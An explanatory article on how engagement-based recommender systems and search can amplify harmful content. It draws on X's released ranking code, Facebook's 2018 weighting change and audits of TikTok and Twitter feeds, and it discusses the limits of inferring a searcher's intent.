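# Recommender systems that amplify harmful content: engagement-based ranking, search queries and the limits of inferring intent

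## How a recommender learns from past use and chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, based on predictions learned from past use. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products or other people's accounts. Recommender systems fill the "For You" feeds of TikTok and X, the suggestions beside a YouTube video and much of the front pages of large online shops. Platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through, so they need software to choose what to show. Most of what it picks is harmless and often welcome, but it can also recommend material that hurts some viewers, to people who never asked for it or who asked for something close to it.

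A person who searches once for help with depression may find related videos in the feed for days. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, reproduced this with new TikTok accounts controlled by software. On the first day, each account made two searches, such as "depression help" and "mental health advice", watched fourteen of the results and never searched again. Some accounts then skipped every mental-health video after a few seconds, but such videos still made up 11 to 13 percent of their feeds over the week. Every account in the audit had searched, so some of these videos might have appeared without the searches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the share was about one video in eleven in a real user's feed examined by The Washington Post.

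Someone who enters such a query may be ill or may be writing a school essay. The feed can be much the same in both cases because of the information available to the software.

### Learning from co-use

A recommender learns mostly from a log of past use. Whenever someone opens the app, the platform records what it showed them, how long they watched, and whether they clicked, liked, replied, shared or scrolled past. This recorded behaviour is called engagement. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The definition leaves open whether that correlation exists.

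Collaborative filtering, a long-established way of using the log, ignores what the items contain and looks only at who used what. If people who watched A also watched B, it recommends B to a person who has just watched A. An invented example with six people and four videos shows the method. A 1 means the person watched the video to the end, a 0 means they did not, and a question mark means they have not yet come across it.

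| | Video A | Video B | Video C | Video D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ella | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Farid | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

To choose Farid's next video, the recommender uses the records of the four other people who finished A. Three of them also finished B, one finished C and one finished D. Raw counts like these favour popular items, because a video that everybody watches is paired with every other video, so engineers usually correct for popularity. A common correction, cosine similarity, divides the number of people who finished both videos by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. This gives 3/√(4 × 3), or about 0.87, for A and B, and 1/√(4 × 2), or about 0.35, for A and C and for A and D. B scores highest, so the recommender shows it to Farid, which is a sensible choice on the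 evidence in the table.

Suppose that in video A a young woman describes her depression. Video B could be a psychologist explaining how to get through a bad night or a montage that makes self-harm look beautiful, and the arithmetic would be the same. The table also doesn't record intent, meaning the purpose for which a person searches or watches, as distinct from the topic. Ana may be a nurse and Chloe may be in serious trouble, but both their rows are 1, 1, 0, 0.

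Much of the method's appeal is that it ignores meaning, so it works in any language or medium and nobody has to describe the items first. It fails on a new video, whose column is empty because nobody has watched it yet. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. Content-based filtering helps with new videos by comparing an item's features, such as its words, images or sounds, with those of items the person engaged with before. Howard and colleagues report that most platforms combine the two approaches. But content features don't automatically solve the problem with video B. The psychologist's video and the montage are close in topic to A and to each other, so a content-based system would tell them apart only if someone had built, or a model had learned, a feature that captures that particular difference.

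A real platform's table would have many millions of rows and columns, with nearly every cell empty. Modern systems train a model instead of comparing columns directly. The model gives every person and every item an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training goes through the log and adjusts the numbers a little at a time, moving each person's list closer to those of items they engaged with and away from those of items they ignored. Items that people use together, or that are alike in content, end up close together.

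The usual measure of closeness is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With lists of two numbers, a person at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.2) score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The same person and a post at (0.1, 0.9) score 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Retrieval then finds the items with the highest scores for this person, which is called nearest-neighbour search. Real embeddings are longer. The small demonstration model that X (2026) released with its feed code in May uses 256 numbers.

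No one assigns meanings to the regions of this map. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited an earlier release of X's code, describe a component called SimClusters that sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities by whom and what they have in common. The release doesn't explain what any community stands for. A community of amateur bakers and a community of people who post about wanting to die would both be identified only by index numbers. Cold start also affects this component, since the code fetches one of the SimClusters scores only for posts with at least nine likes.

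A search query can also have an embedding, which may explain part of the TikTok result. Jamie and colleagues suggest that expressions of distress and requests for help have similar embeddings and therefore lead to similar recommendations. This is a conjecture, since they could observe only the feed and not the embeddings, but it is plausible given how such systems work.

### From millions of items to one screen

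A model that predicts one person's behaviour in detail takes too much computation to run on every item a platform holds. Large recommenders therefore first use a simpler method to select a smaller set of items, then use the detailed model to rank that set.

The first stage, candidate sourcing, retrieves items that are possibly worth showing, called candidates. Some come from accounts that the person follows, others from nearest-neighbour search or lists of popular items. Ranking then gives each candidate a score. Most social platforms use engagement-based ranking, in which a model estimates how likely the person is to like the item, reply to it, watch it through and so on, and the system orders the items by a weighted sum of those probabilities. Filtering removes items that the person has already seen, that are too old, or that carry a label such as "spam" or "gore". Mixing combines the remaining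 items with advertisements and other modules to make the page.

The order of the stages differs between platforms. In the typical workflow Howard and colleagues describe, the platform removes material that violates its policies before selecting candidates, and at the end it partly re-ranks the list so that consecutive items are not too alike. X filters both before and after ranking.

Reducing harmful recommendations requires knowing which stage to change. Ranking weights affect only items that have already become candidates. If an item becomes a candidate because people with a similar history watched it, changing the filters will help only if the item has a label the filters can use.

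### Search, autocomplete, related items and feeds

A platform usually offers several ways to find things, and they differ in how much the person has to state. A search engine looks for indexed material that matches a query. Autocomplete suggests whole queries after a few letters, or before the person has typed anything, based largely on what other people have typed. "Related items" starts from the video or product on the screen. A feed only requires the person to open the app, and it uses the account's history in place of a query.

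These surfaces use much the same data. Searches can enter the history that the feed draws on; TikTok tracks the videos a user searches for, according to Discover Magazine's *TikTok's Algorithm and How It Affects Your Viewing Experience*. What someone watches can also affect which searches the app suggests. A reporter in the NZ Herald was watching TikTok videos with a sound clip in which a character says he feels sad all the time, and the app prompted the reporter to search for that phrase. The reporter did so, scrolled through the results for about fifteen minutes, and returned to the For You page, where the first few videos looked random. After about five minutes of swiping, a post that referred to self-harm appeared, and three minutes later one that mentioned suicide. More such posts followed in quick succession.

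The journalist's session shows a loop in which a video led the app to suggest a query the journalist had not thought of, the query led to more videos, and the feed then moved in the same direction. One session cannot separate the effect of the search from the effect of fifteen minutes of viewing. In a log, a suggested query that someone accepted may look very similar to one that someone typed unprompted.

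When someone types a search query, they are requesting material on that topic, and showing it is the right response. A day later, the recommender can treat the same query as evidence of the person's tastes when choosing what to show in their feed, though they may have wanted an answer only once.

### One post through X's released code

Most platforms keep their recommenders secret, so a general account like the one above is hard to check against a working system. X is the best-documented exception. It published much of its code in March 2023 and a large update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, then traced the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished timeline to its sources. In their audit, published in November 2026, they track one reply through the code. It was written by a user with a paid blue checkmark and is being considered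 for a viewer who does not follow that user.

The reply enters through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from outside the viewer's network. These posts and those from accounts the viewer follows make up about 1,700 candidates. The first filters drop the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or a duplicate, or if the viewer has already seen it. The system then attaches information to the reply, including the author's checkmark and a similarity score between viewer and post. If X has turned the option on, the system also attaches labels produced by Grok, the large language model of the affiliated company xAI.

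Then comes ranking. A model called Navi predicts 15 probabilities, one for each kind of engagement. With *p₁* to *p₁₅* for the probabilities and *w₁* to *w₁₅* for the weights that X gives them, the base score is

score = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *w₁₅p₁₅*

Two multipliers lower the result, one because the post comes from outside the viewer's network and the other because it is a reply. Each is 0.75 by default, so the reply keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its base score. After scoring, four optional filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system combines the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

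This describes the released code, and the live service may work differently. X sets the production weights elsewhere, and every weight in the 2025 release defaults to zero.

In January 2026 X published a second, rewritten recommender in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. This version ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, an earlier xAI model whose code is public. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, pointed out that the January release contained the formula but no weights and no trained model. X added a small trained model and a set of content classifiers in May. On 13 August it published the production configuration, including the weights, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site. The same release included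 the systems that detect and filter out problematic posts, as Pensler reported the next day in *Auf GitHub*.

People easily confuse the two code bases, partly because the new ranking model's name, Phoenix, already appears in the 2025 code. There it refers to an alternative model that makes 13 predictions and is off by default.

| | 2025 release | Separate 2026 repository |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025, as an update to the 2023 code | January 2026, with updates in May and August |
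| Ranking model | Navi, an external service | Phoenix, a transformer adapted from Grok-1 |
| Main input to ranking | Many separate features, such as the author's checkmark | The viewer's engagement history |
| Weights | Zero by default; real values withheld | Published in August |
| Covered by Bekavac and Mayer | Yes | No |

The formula is the same in both. Under the August weights, a predicted like counts 0.5, a predicted reply 5 and a predicted report to the moderators −234. If a viewer has a 4 percent chance of liking a post, a 1 percent chance of replying to it and a 0.002 percent chance of reporting it, these terms add up to 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.005, or about 0.065. The weight on reports looks very large, but it multiplies a probability, and the probability of a report is on average less than a thousandth of that of a like, as X's developers explained in a note that Antipov relays. The claim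 that one actual report cancels 468 actual likes, which spread quickly after the release, is therefore wrong.

According to X's documentation, Phoenix scores each candidate without access to the others, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. This makes scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. It also means that a bleak post's score can't reflect the four bleak posts already above it. Any correction for repetition has to come after scoring. One later step lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and another, in the August code, reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Neither step, as described, limits how much of one theme a person sees in an evening.

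### What language models add

Language models, and the technology behind them, now do two different jobs in these systems. One is to label items. In X's 2025 code, Grok can attach 13 annotations to a post, including its topic, whether it is violent, adult or low quality, and a "slop" score. The system stores these so that later steps can use them without running the model again. The classifiers in the 2026 repository sort posts into categories, detect spam and help enforce X's policies. Such labels improve on the table of ones and zeros, because a model can label a post before anyone has seen it, which eases the cold-start problem, and can in principle distinguish the psychologist from the montage. It is unclear how well Grok does this, since the 2025 release contains neither Grok's instructions nor definitions of its labels.

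The other job is ranking from raw history. In older systems, engineers chose which facts about a viewer and a post the ranking model should receive, and built a feature for each. X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the new system. Phoenix takes in the sequence of posts the viewer liked, replied to, shared and so on, and predicts what the viewer will do with each candidate. The phrase "Grok-based" can mislead, because Phoenix has the architecture of a language model but does not converse or reason in words about what would be good for the viewer. Like Navi, it outputs a set of engagement probabilities.

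A sequence holds more information than a count. It records whether someone watched three videos about depression in one night or over a year, and a model can learn that the two patterns predict different behaviour. Such a system may therefore pick up something related to purpose, but only if it helps to predict the next click or the next minute of viewing. If the nurse and the person in trouble go on to watch the same videos for the same length of time, the training gives the model no reason to tell them apart.

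Labels have a similar limit. Even a perfect label describes only what a video contains, not why Ana or Chloe opened it, and the same video may be useful to one and bad for the other. Better language models can identify content more accurately, but that doesn't automatically reveal a viewer's purpose.

### Three senses of "harmful"

"Harmful content" covers three kinds of material that platforms and courts treat differently. The first is illegal content, which in Britain, Howard and colleagues note, includes terrorist material, the sexual exploitation of children and content that encourages or assists suicide. The second is content that breaks a platform's own rules, which may forbid much that the law allows. The third is lawful and within the rules but likely to hurt some of those who see it. For example, a diet video that most viewers find dull may be dangerous to someone with an eating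 disorder. Writers often switch between these senses, so a figure for "harmful recommendations" means little unless it is clear which kind the author counted.

Borderline content is material that comes close to breaking a platform's rules without doing so. Both lawyers and engineers make this distinction. The documentation that Twitter (now X) published with its code in 2023 describes one score for borderline posts and another for posts that violate its terms. Borderline content often overlaps with lawful material that hurts some viewers, but some of that material, such as the diet video, may not come close to breaking any rule.

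"Amplification" means more exposure to a kind of content than a stated baseline feed, such as a chronological one, would have given. A harmful video in somebody's feed is not enough to show amplification, because the baseline feed might have included it too.

The three senses make a practical difference to the pipeline. Once a platform has identified an item as illegal or against its rules, it has grounds to remove it, and a removed item can't be a candidate. Harmful material that is lawful and within the rules usually stays. It can pass every filter without any filter having failed, and reach the ranking stage alongside ordinary content such as recipes and football. Its position then depends on how likely the viewer is to engage with it and how much weight the platform gives each kind of engagement.

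## Why ranking by predicted engagement can favour harmful material

A lawful but hurtful post that has passed the filters competes with every other candidate on its score. X's sum of 15 terms is one instance of a general formula:

score = Σ *wₖpₖ*

Here *pₖ* and *wₖ* are the probability and weight of action *k*. A model learns the probabilities from the log. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that predicting a reaction is a forecasting task. People at the company choose the weights by judging what each reaction is worth. The formula has no term for whether the post benefits the viewer, so harmful material gains whenever it draws more of the actions with large weights.

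### Two posts and one weight

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. Post A, a picture of a friend's puppy, has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply. Post B, which mocks people who vote the other way, has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply. In documentation Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. Measured in likes, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235 and B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.58. B ranks first, although the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like A.

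If a reply counts the same as a like, A ranks higher. The order flips when the reply weight *r* exceeds 4, the solution to 0.10 + 0.005*r* = 0.04 + 0.02*r*.

| Value of a reply, in likes | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.105 | 0.060 | A |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.120 | Tie |
| 10 (X, August 2026) | 0.150 | 0.240 | B |
| 27 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.235 | 0.580 | B |

X's 2023 weights are out of date, and its August 2026 weights have also changed. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December a like had a weight of 0.708 and a reply between two accounts that follow each other had a weight of 20, about 28 times as much. Most other large platforms keep their production weights secret, so outsiders cannot add them to the table.

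A high reply weight can promote harmless posts as well as jibes. For example, a request for a good local plumber might also draw more replies than a post about a puppy, and the weight would promote it for the same reason. Whether such a weight favours harmful material depends on what people on that platform tend to reply to, which has to be measured.

B's score is about two and a half times A's, but B won't necessarily reach two and a half times as many viewers. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who examined Twitter's 2023 code release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned against treating scores as reach. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their audience could have grown by a larger or smaller factor, depending on how people responded and how the system then learned from those responses.

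Negative weights can reverse the result. According to Mick, X gave a predicted click on "not interested" a weight of −43.2 in August. Under that month's weights, A scores 0.075 of X's points and B scores 0.12. B's lead of 0.045 disappears if B is only about 0.1 percentage points more likely than A to provoke a "not interested" click. Negative weights protect people from material that annoys them, but they give much less protection against material that attracts the people it hurts. Someone with an eating disorder may watch a diet video to the end, save it and never click "not interested".

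### Exposure, data and the people who post

The log contains reactions only to what the platform has already shown. The system uses those reactions to choose what to show next, so small chance differences in exposure can grow.

Suppose 5 percent of viewers would like each of two new posts, C and D. The platform shows each post to 20 people, and C gets two likes while D gets none. A post with a 5 percent rate gets no likes from 20 viewers more than a third of the time. A crude system would now estimate 10 percent for C and zero for D, show C to thousands of people and drop D. C's estimate soon falls to the true 5 percent, but D's stays at zero because nobody sees D any more and the system gets no new data to correct it. Real models also use data from similar posts and rarely make errors this large, and some platforms reserve a little exposure for untested material. According to Mick's reading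 of the code, the platform X shows strangers some new posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, at around the sixteenth position in the feed.

The feedback loop enlarges any initial advantage a post has in attracting engagement, whether or not the post is harmful. If a person replies to three infuriating posts in an evening, the system logs three new examples of what that person replies to, and their next feed may contain more infuriating posts.

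Ranking also affects what people post, because they can see what gets attention and make more of it. Four days after X published its weights, Hutchinson (2026) passed on advice about working within the system in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. Antipov wrote in his headline that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like. On 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick quotes X as saying that predicted replies to a post with the reply label "are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline", but he could not confirm that this was fully switched on. Writers were seeking replies long before anyone published a weight, so the release did not create the problem. But a platform that rewards one action heavily should expect posts designed to provoke it.

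### Facebook in 2018

In the best-known case of a platform changing its ranking weights, Facebook announced in January 2018 that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", above all posts that friends and family would discuss. The change was meant to make the feed healthier, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited research suggesting that connecting with people is better for well-being than passively reading or watching.

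In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on the points system behind the change, using internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. A like counted for one point, a reshare without text for five and a significant comment for 30. If every reply in the two-post example counts as a significant comment, post A scores 0.25 and post B 0.64. Facebook used comments and reshares to measure conversation, but people comment on posts that enrage them as well as posts they enjoy. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

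The documents also contain a rare description of people changing what they post in response to the ranking. European political parties told Facebook that the ranking change had pushed them towards attacks. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent, and blamed the new ranking. Parties have other reasons to attack each other, and this party was describing its own conduct, but a shift towards negative posts is what one would expect from the ranking weights.

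In November of the same year, Zuckerberg claimed more broadly, in a note on how Facebook governs content, that people engage more, on average, as material gets closer to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. His graph shows engagement rising towards the limit and falling to zero beyond it, where Facebook removes the post. The often repeated idea that borderline content is the most engaging comes from this note.

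Zuckerberg added that the pattern holds wherever Facebook sets the limit. If so, engagement rises with a post's severity across the whole range, not because the post is close to breaking a rule. A stricter rule would remove the most severe posts, but the most severe of those left would still have the same advantage over milder ones. This is an argument for changing the ranking as well as the rules, and Zuckerberg used it to justify demotion, which lowers an item's ranking score but leaves it available.

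The claim is plausible, and it came from someone with access to the data and little reason to invent an unflattering finding. But the curve had no numbers on it, and Facebook did not publish the research behind it. The claim was also about averages across many kinds of content on one platform, before most of the changes of the past eight years. It can't establish that a particular kind of borderline video gets more engagement on TikTok today.

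### What Twitter users saw and what they said they wanted

Outsiders can test part of the idea by comparing an engagement-ranked feed with another feed for the same person. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's personalised ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read the tweets from both lists in random order and reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The last answer is a stated preference, which is what people say they want rather than what their behaviour suggests.

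The researchers registered their analysis in advance. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings vary. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. A positive number means the engagement-ranked list had more of the quality being rated.

| Readers' judgement | Engagement-ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
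| Author expresses anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Political tweet attacks the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

In the engagement-ranked list, 62 percent of the political tweets expressed anger and 46 percent attacked the other side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological list. Participants would have seen most of this anger anyway, but the ranking added to it. It also chose political tweets that they wanted less than those in the chronological list. A system that maximises engagement can have both effects if people respond to posts they would rather not have seen.

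Political opponents wrote 16 percent of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked list, compared with 11 percent in the other list. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but largely because tweets from opponents dropped out. Hostility towards opponents did not fall. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder, and Twitter had already selected half of those for engagement.

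The audit compared two complete lists, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking weights. Twitter's personalised feed could include tweets from accounts that the participant didn't follow, and some of the extra anger may have come from those tweets being available to rank, rather than from the weights. The chronological list is also an imperfect baseline. If years of engagement ranking had led people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in both lists, and the difference between the lists would understate the long-run effect.

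### Replies as a route for anger

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), tried to find out which kind of engagement is responsible. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and gave them a standard survey about 19 personal values, such as tradition, security, caring and the protection of nature. A browser extension recorded each participant's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers used Following as the baseline to see which values For You amplified.

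People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the correlation between a person's values and the values amplified by X's For You feed was negative overall. The feed gave extra exposure to posts about tradition, rules and security and less to posts about caring, dependability and nature. The misalignment affected supporters of both parties, but *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East, reports that it was more than four times as large for Democrats.

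For the next 24 hours the team recorded what participants did on X. They mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that slightly conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the 2023 weights can make up for their rarity. In 100 interactions, the 6.8 replies would be worth about 92 points, at 13.5 points each. The other 93.2 interactions would be worth about 47 points if they were all likes, at half a point each, or about 93 if they were all reposts, at one point each. Replies would then supply between half and two thirds of the total. The real formula uses predicted probabilities, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how occasional arguing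 in replies could affect ranking more than frequent likes and reposts.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates its case in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of their engagement went to posts they agreed with, and the conflict was in the replies.

It is less certain that replies caused the misalignment, because Epstein and colleagues observed feeds without changing any ranking weights. They also found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform tended to fit Republican values. A recommender that favoured popular posts would therefore show Democrats many posts they dislike, even if they never replied to anything. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content or that Democrats might argue more, and declined to speculate further.

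In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by confirming that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. He wrote that X had known about the effect and had, a month earlier, multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for the reduction, but people who have run a product rarely name the component at fault. People argue with strangers more than with friends, so it makes sense that giving more weight to predicted replies on friends' posts would reduce ragebait.

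In a related experiment, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted in their feeds, and a tool reordered their posts to match. The new order had no correlation with the engagement order. This suggests that engagement-based ranking doesn't reflect the values people would choose, which is a less serious problem than ranking against those values.

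### When replies point the other way

A reply can also be a sign of thought. Li and Gao build on the distinction between impulsive and considered choice, and treat replies as considered because they require reading and writing, while a like takes a single click. From about 40 million posts on X about the 2024 American election, they compared posts linking to publishers on a list of unreliable sites with posts linking to mainstream news. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of all replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to the unreliable sites, and 46 percent for those linking to mainstream news.

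Misleading material of this kind therefore depends more on quick reactions. In a weighted sum, those reactions can substitute for replies at a fixed rate. Under the 2023 weights, 27 predicted likes count as much as one predicted reply, however few replies the post will get. In a simulation of the 2023 ranking, halving the reply weight moved exposure slightly towards unreliable links, and 74 percent of 2,083 other weightings did the same. The weights X published in August 2026 made no statistically detectable difference.

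Together with the work on values, this suggests that adjusting one number may not fix a feed. Lowering the weight on replies should mean fewer posts that people argue with, but it may also promote links to unreliable sites. The simulation is limited because it predicts only replies, reposts, likes and quotes, not reports or "not interested" clicks. It also classifies posts by publisher, so a true story on an unreliable site counts as unreliable. But the basic observation about engagement comes from real posts and doesn't depend on the simulation.

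### Fitness videos and the direction of cause

Evidence on lawful material that may hurt viewers' health is thinner. *The Body as Status* (Curry, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,210 TikTok videos found through fitness terms such as "swole", "aggressive cut" and "tren" (a steroid). Sixteen experts, including clinical psychologists and social workers, rated each video from 1 to 5 for how much it might harm an impressionable young man's body image. Videos with higher ratings had more views, likes, shares and comments, as did videos with more muscular bodies.

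This is a correlation, and it could arise in several ways. Viewers may respond more to videos of extreme physiques, and TikTok may then recommend those videos more widely. TikTok may instead have recommended the videos first for some other reason, which would raise every count because more people would see them. Or muscular creators may have more followers. Comparing likes per view would help to distinguish these explanations, as would random variation in which videos people see.

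The ratings are also uncertain. Two experts scored each video, and their statistical agreement was only moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By theme, videos about supplements and steroids had the highest harm ratings, but videos about masculinity drew the most engagement. This doesn't fully fit Curry and colleagues' claim that the most engaging content is also the most harmful.

### How far the mechanism reaches

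Engagement is also evidence that people got something they wanted. They share recipes that work and watch clear explanations to the end. Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms* describes Facebook's ranking as an effort to find what users consider more interesting. It also notes that people have blamed algorithms for many ills, including the elections of both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Such claims deserve some suspicion when they attribute opposite outcomes to the same cause. In the Twitter audit, participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets when all topics were counted, which gives the defence of engagement ranking a little support. Milli and colleagues themselves do not want platforms to abandon engagement data, because it is plentiful and carries some information about what people value, while surveys are sparse and expensive.

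Much harmful material is dull or repellent. Most people scroll past a clumsy scam, and few like it. In Li and Gao's election data, posts with unreliable links got on average about a third as many impressions as posts with mainstream links. This counts against any general rule that more harmful posts are seen more, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking amplified either kind, because big news organisations start with large followings.

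The evidence that ranking by predicted engagement amplifies harmful material is strongest for angry and hostile political posts on Twitter, now X. A controlled comparison found this amplification, which plausibly works through replies, as a former head of product has confirmed. Researchers such as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) have switched X's feed algorithm on and off to study a separate question, whether the extra anger changes people. For content that comes close to breaking a platform's rules, the main evidence is still Facebook's unpublished research. Findings on misinformation are mixed and depend on which reactions a platform rewards, while the evidence on harmful fitness videos is correlational. None of these studies tested illegal material.

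Recommendations of videos about depression and self-harm may not depend on users engaging with them. In the audit by Jamie and colleagues, the accounts that skipped every mental-health video gave the ranking almost no further engagement to reward, yet the videos kept coming. The system still had their two searches, which showed what words they had used and perhaps what they were looking for.

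## What a search query does and does not reveal about purpose

A search query is usually the clearest statement of interest a platform gets, but it is only a few words long and rarely includes a reason. Someone who types the name of an eating disorder may be ill, recovering, or worried about a daughter who has stopped eating. A clinician may type the same name to find a leaflet, and a moderator may type it to find posts that break the rules.

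For *Exploring Adults' Engagement with Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorder Content Online*, Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson (2026) interviewed 30 British adults who had come across material they felt promoted suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Some had searched for help for a relative. One had seen a man on Instagram who said he was going to kill himself, and looked him up out of fascination. Others wanted the company of people in the same state, or instructions for hurting themselves. One person read about methods over a long period because it brought relief, but had no wish to use them. Another, after weeks of poor sleep and no help with childcare, searched for methods in the early hours and later explained, "I wasn't trying to suicide, I was just trying to sleep."

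The thirty interviews show that one person's purpose can change while the search stays much the same. A participant the report calls Jordan used Reddit forums to recover from an eating disorder because therapy was hard to get. Around the time therapy began, Jordan spent a couple of months looking for tips on losing weight, and relapsed somewhat. The interviews can't show how common each purpose is, and the researchers left out anyone in crisis at the time.

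Sensitive queries fall into several classes, and each fits more than one purpose.

| Class of query | Some people who might type it |
|---|---|
| Name of a condition | A patient, a parent, a student, a nurse |
| Statement of distress | Someone in danger, someone having a bad evening, someone looking for a song |
| Request for help | Someone who is ill, a friend, a teacher |
| Question about a method | Someone planning to act, someone who finds reading about it calming, a crime writer |
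| Insider term from an online community | A member, a former member in recovery, a parent who saw it on a child's phone, a moderator |
| Neighbouring topic, such as dieting | Almost anyone |

### Words, embeddings and past clicks

The simplest way to answer a query is to find items that contain its words. This identifies the topic fairly well, but posts that warn against bulimia and posts that encourage it both contain the word. Adding a word such as "recovery" narrows the search only if people who post use it honestly. One of the British participants found posts tagged as recovery by people who, in the participant's view, had no intention of recovering.

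Matching by embedding doesn't require a query and the content to share words. A model can place "I keep throwing up after meals" close to "bulimia", which helps people who don't know the name of their condition. But purpose remains as hard to infer as in the examples of the psychologist and the montage.

Developers often train query embeddings on past clicks. If people click the same page after typing two different queries, training moves those queries' embeddings closer together. Lin, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Healthcare Search Intent Recognition with Query Representation Learning and Session Context*, tried to improve on this method using the search logs of a health company's website. They grouped queries by the type of document people clicked and trained the model to pull each group together. The resulting clusters still matched the intents poorly, scoring 0.07 on a scale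 where 0 is what random grouping would give and 1 is a perfect match. The same model without this training scored 0.05.

A search engine can also rank results higher when earlier searchers who typed the same words clicked on them. The click counts combine the choices of people who wanted different things, so they are a limited guide to any one searcher's purpose, though a person's own click may reveal more about purpose than the words they typed.

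### A thousand searches

Suppose 1,000 people type the same query, and 200 of them want an item that is lawful but harmful. Those 200 click it 80 percent of the time. The other 800 want something else but click it 10 percent of the time, because they are curious or misled by the title. The item's average click rate is therefore 24 percent, which ranks it above a supportive item that both groups click 20 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any ranking based on average click rates.

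| | Clicks from the 200 | Clicks from the 800 | Total | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | 160 | 80 | 240 | 24% |
| Supportive item | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

The harmful item ranks first, although four in five searchers did not want it, because the minority's preference for it was strong enough to outweigh the majority's weak preference for something else.

The group can be even smaller than this. If a share *s* of the searchers want the harmful item, its click rate is 0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), or 0.1 + 0.7*s*. That exceeds 0.2 when *s* is greater than one seventh, so about 143 people in 1,000 are enough. Once the item is at the top, it also gets clicks from people who just try the first result, unless the engineers correct for position.

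If the search engine could identify which group each person belonged to, it could rank results separately for each group. The 800 would then see the supportive item first, because they click it twice as often as the harmful one. The 200 would still see the harmful item first, by 80 percent to 20, and some of them may be the people it is most likely to hurt. Identifying people's purposes better therefore helps the 200 only if the platform also stops treating a click as proof that it should show the item.

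### Rare and specific queries

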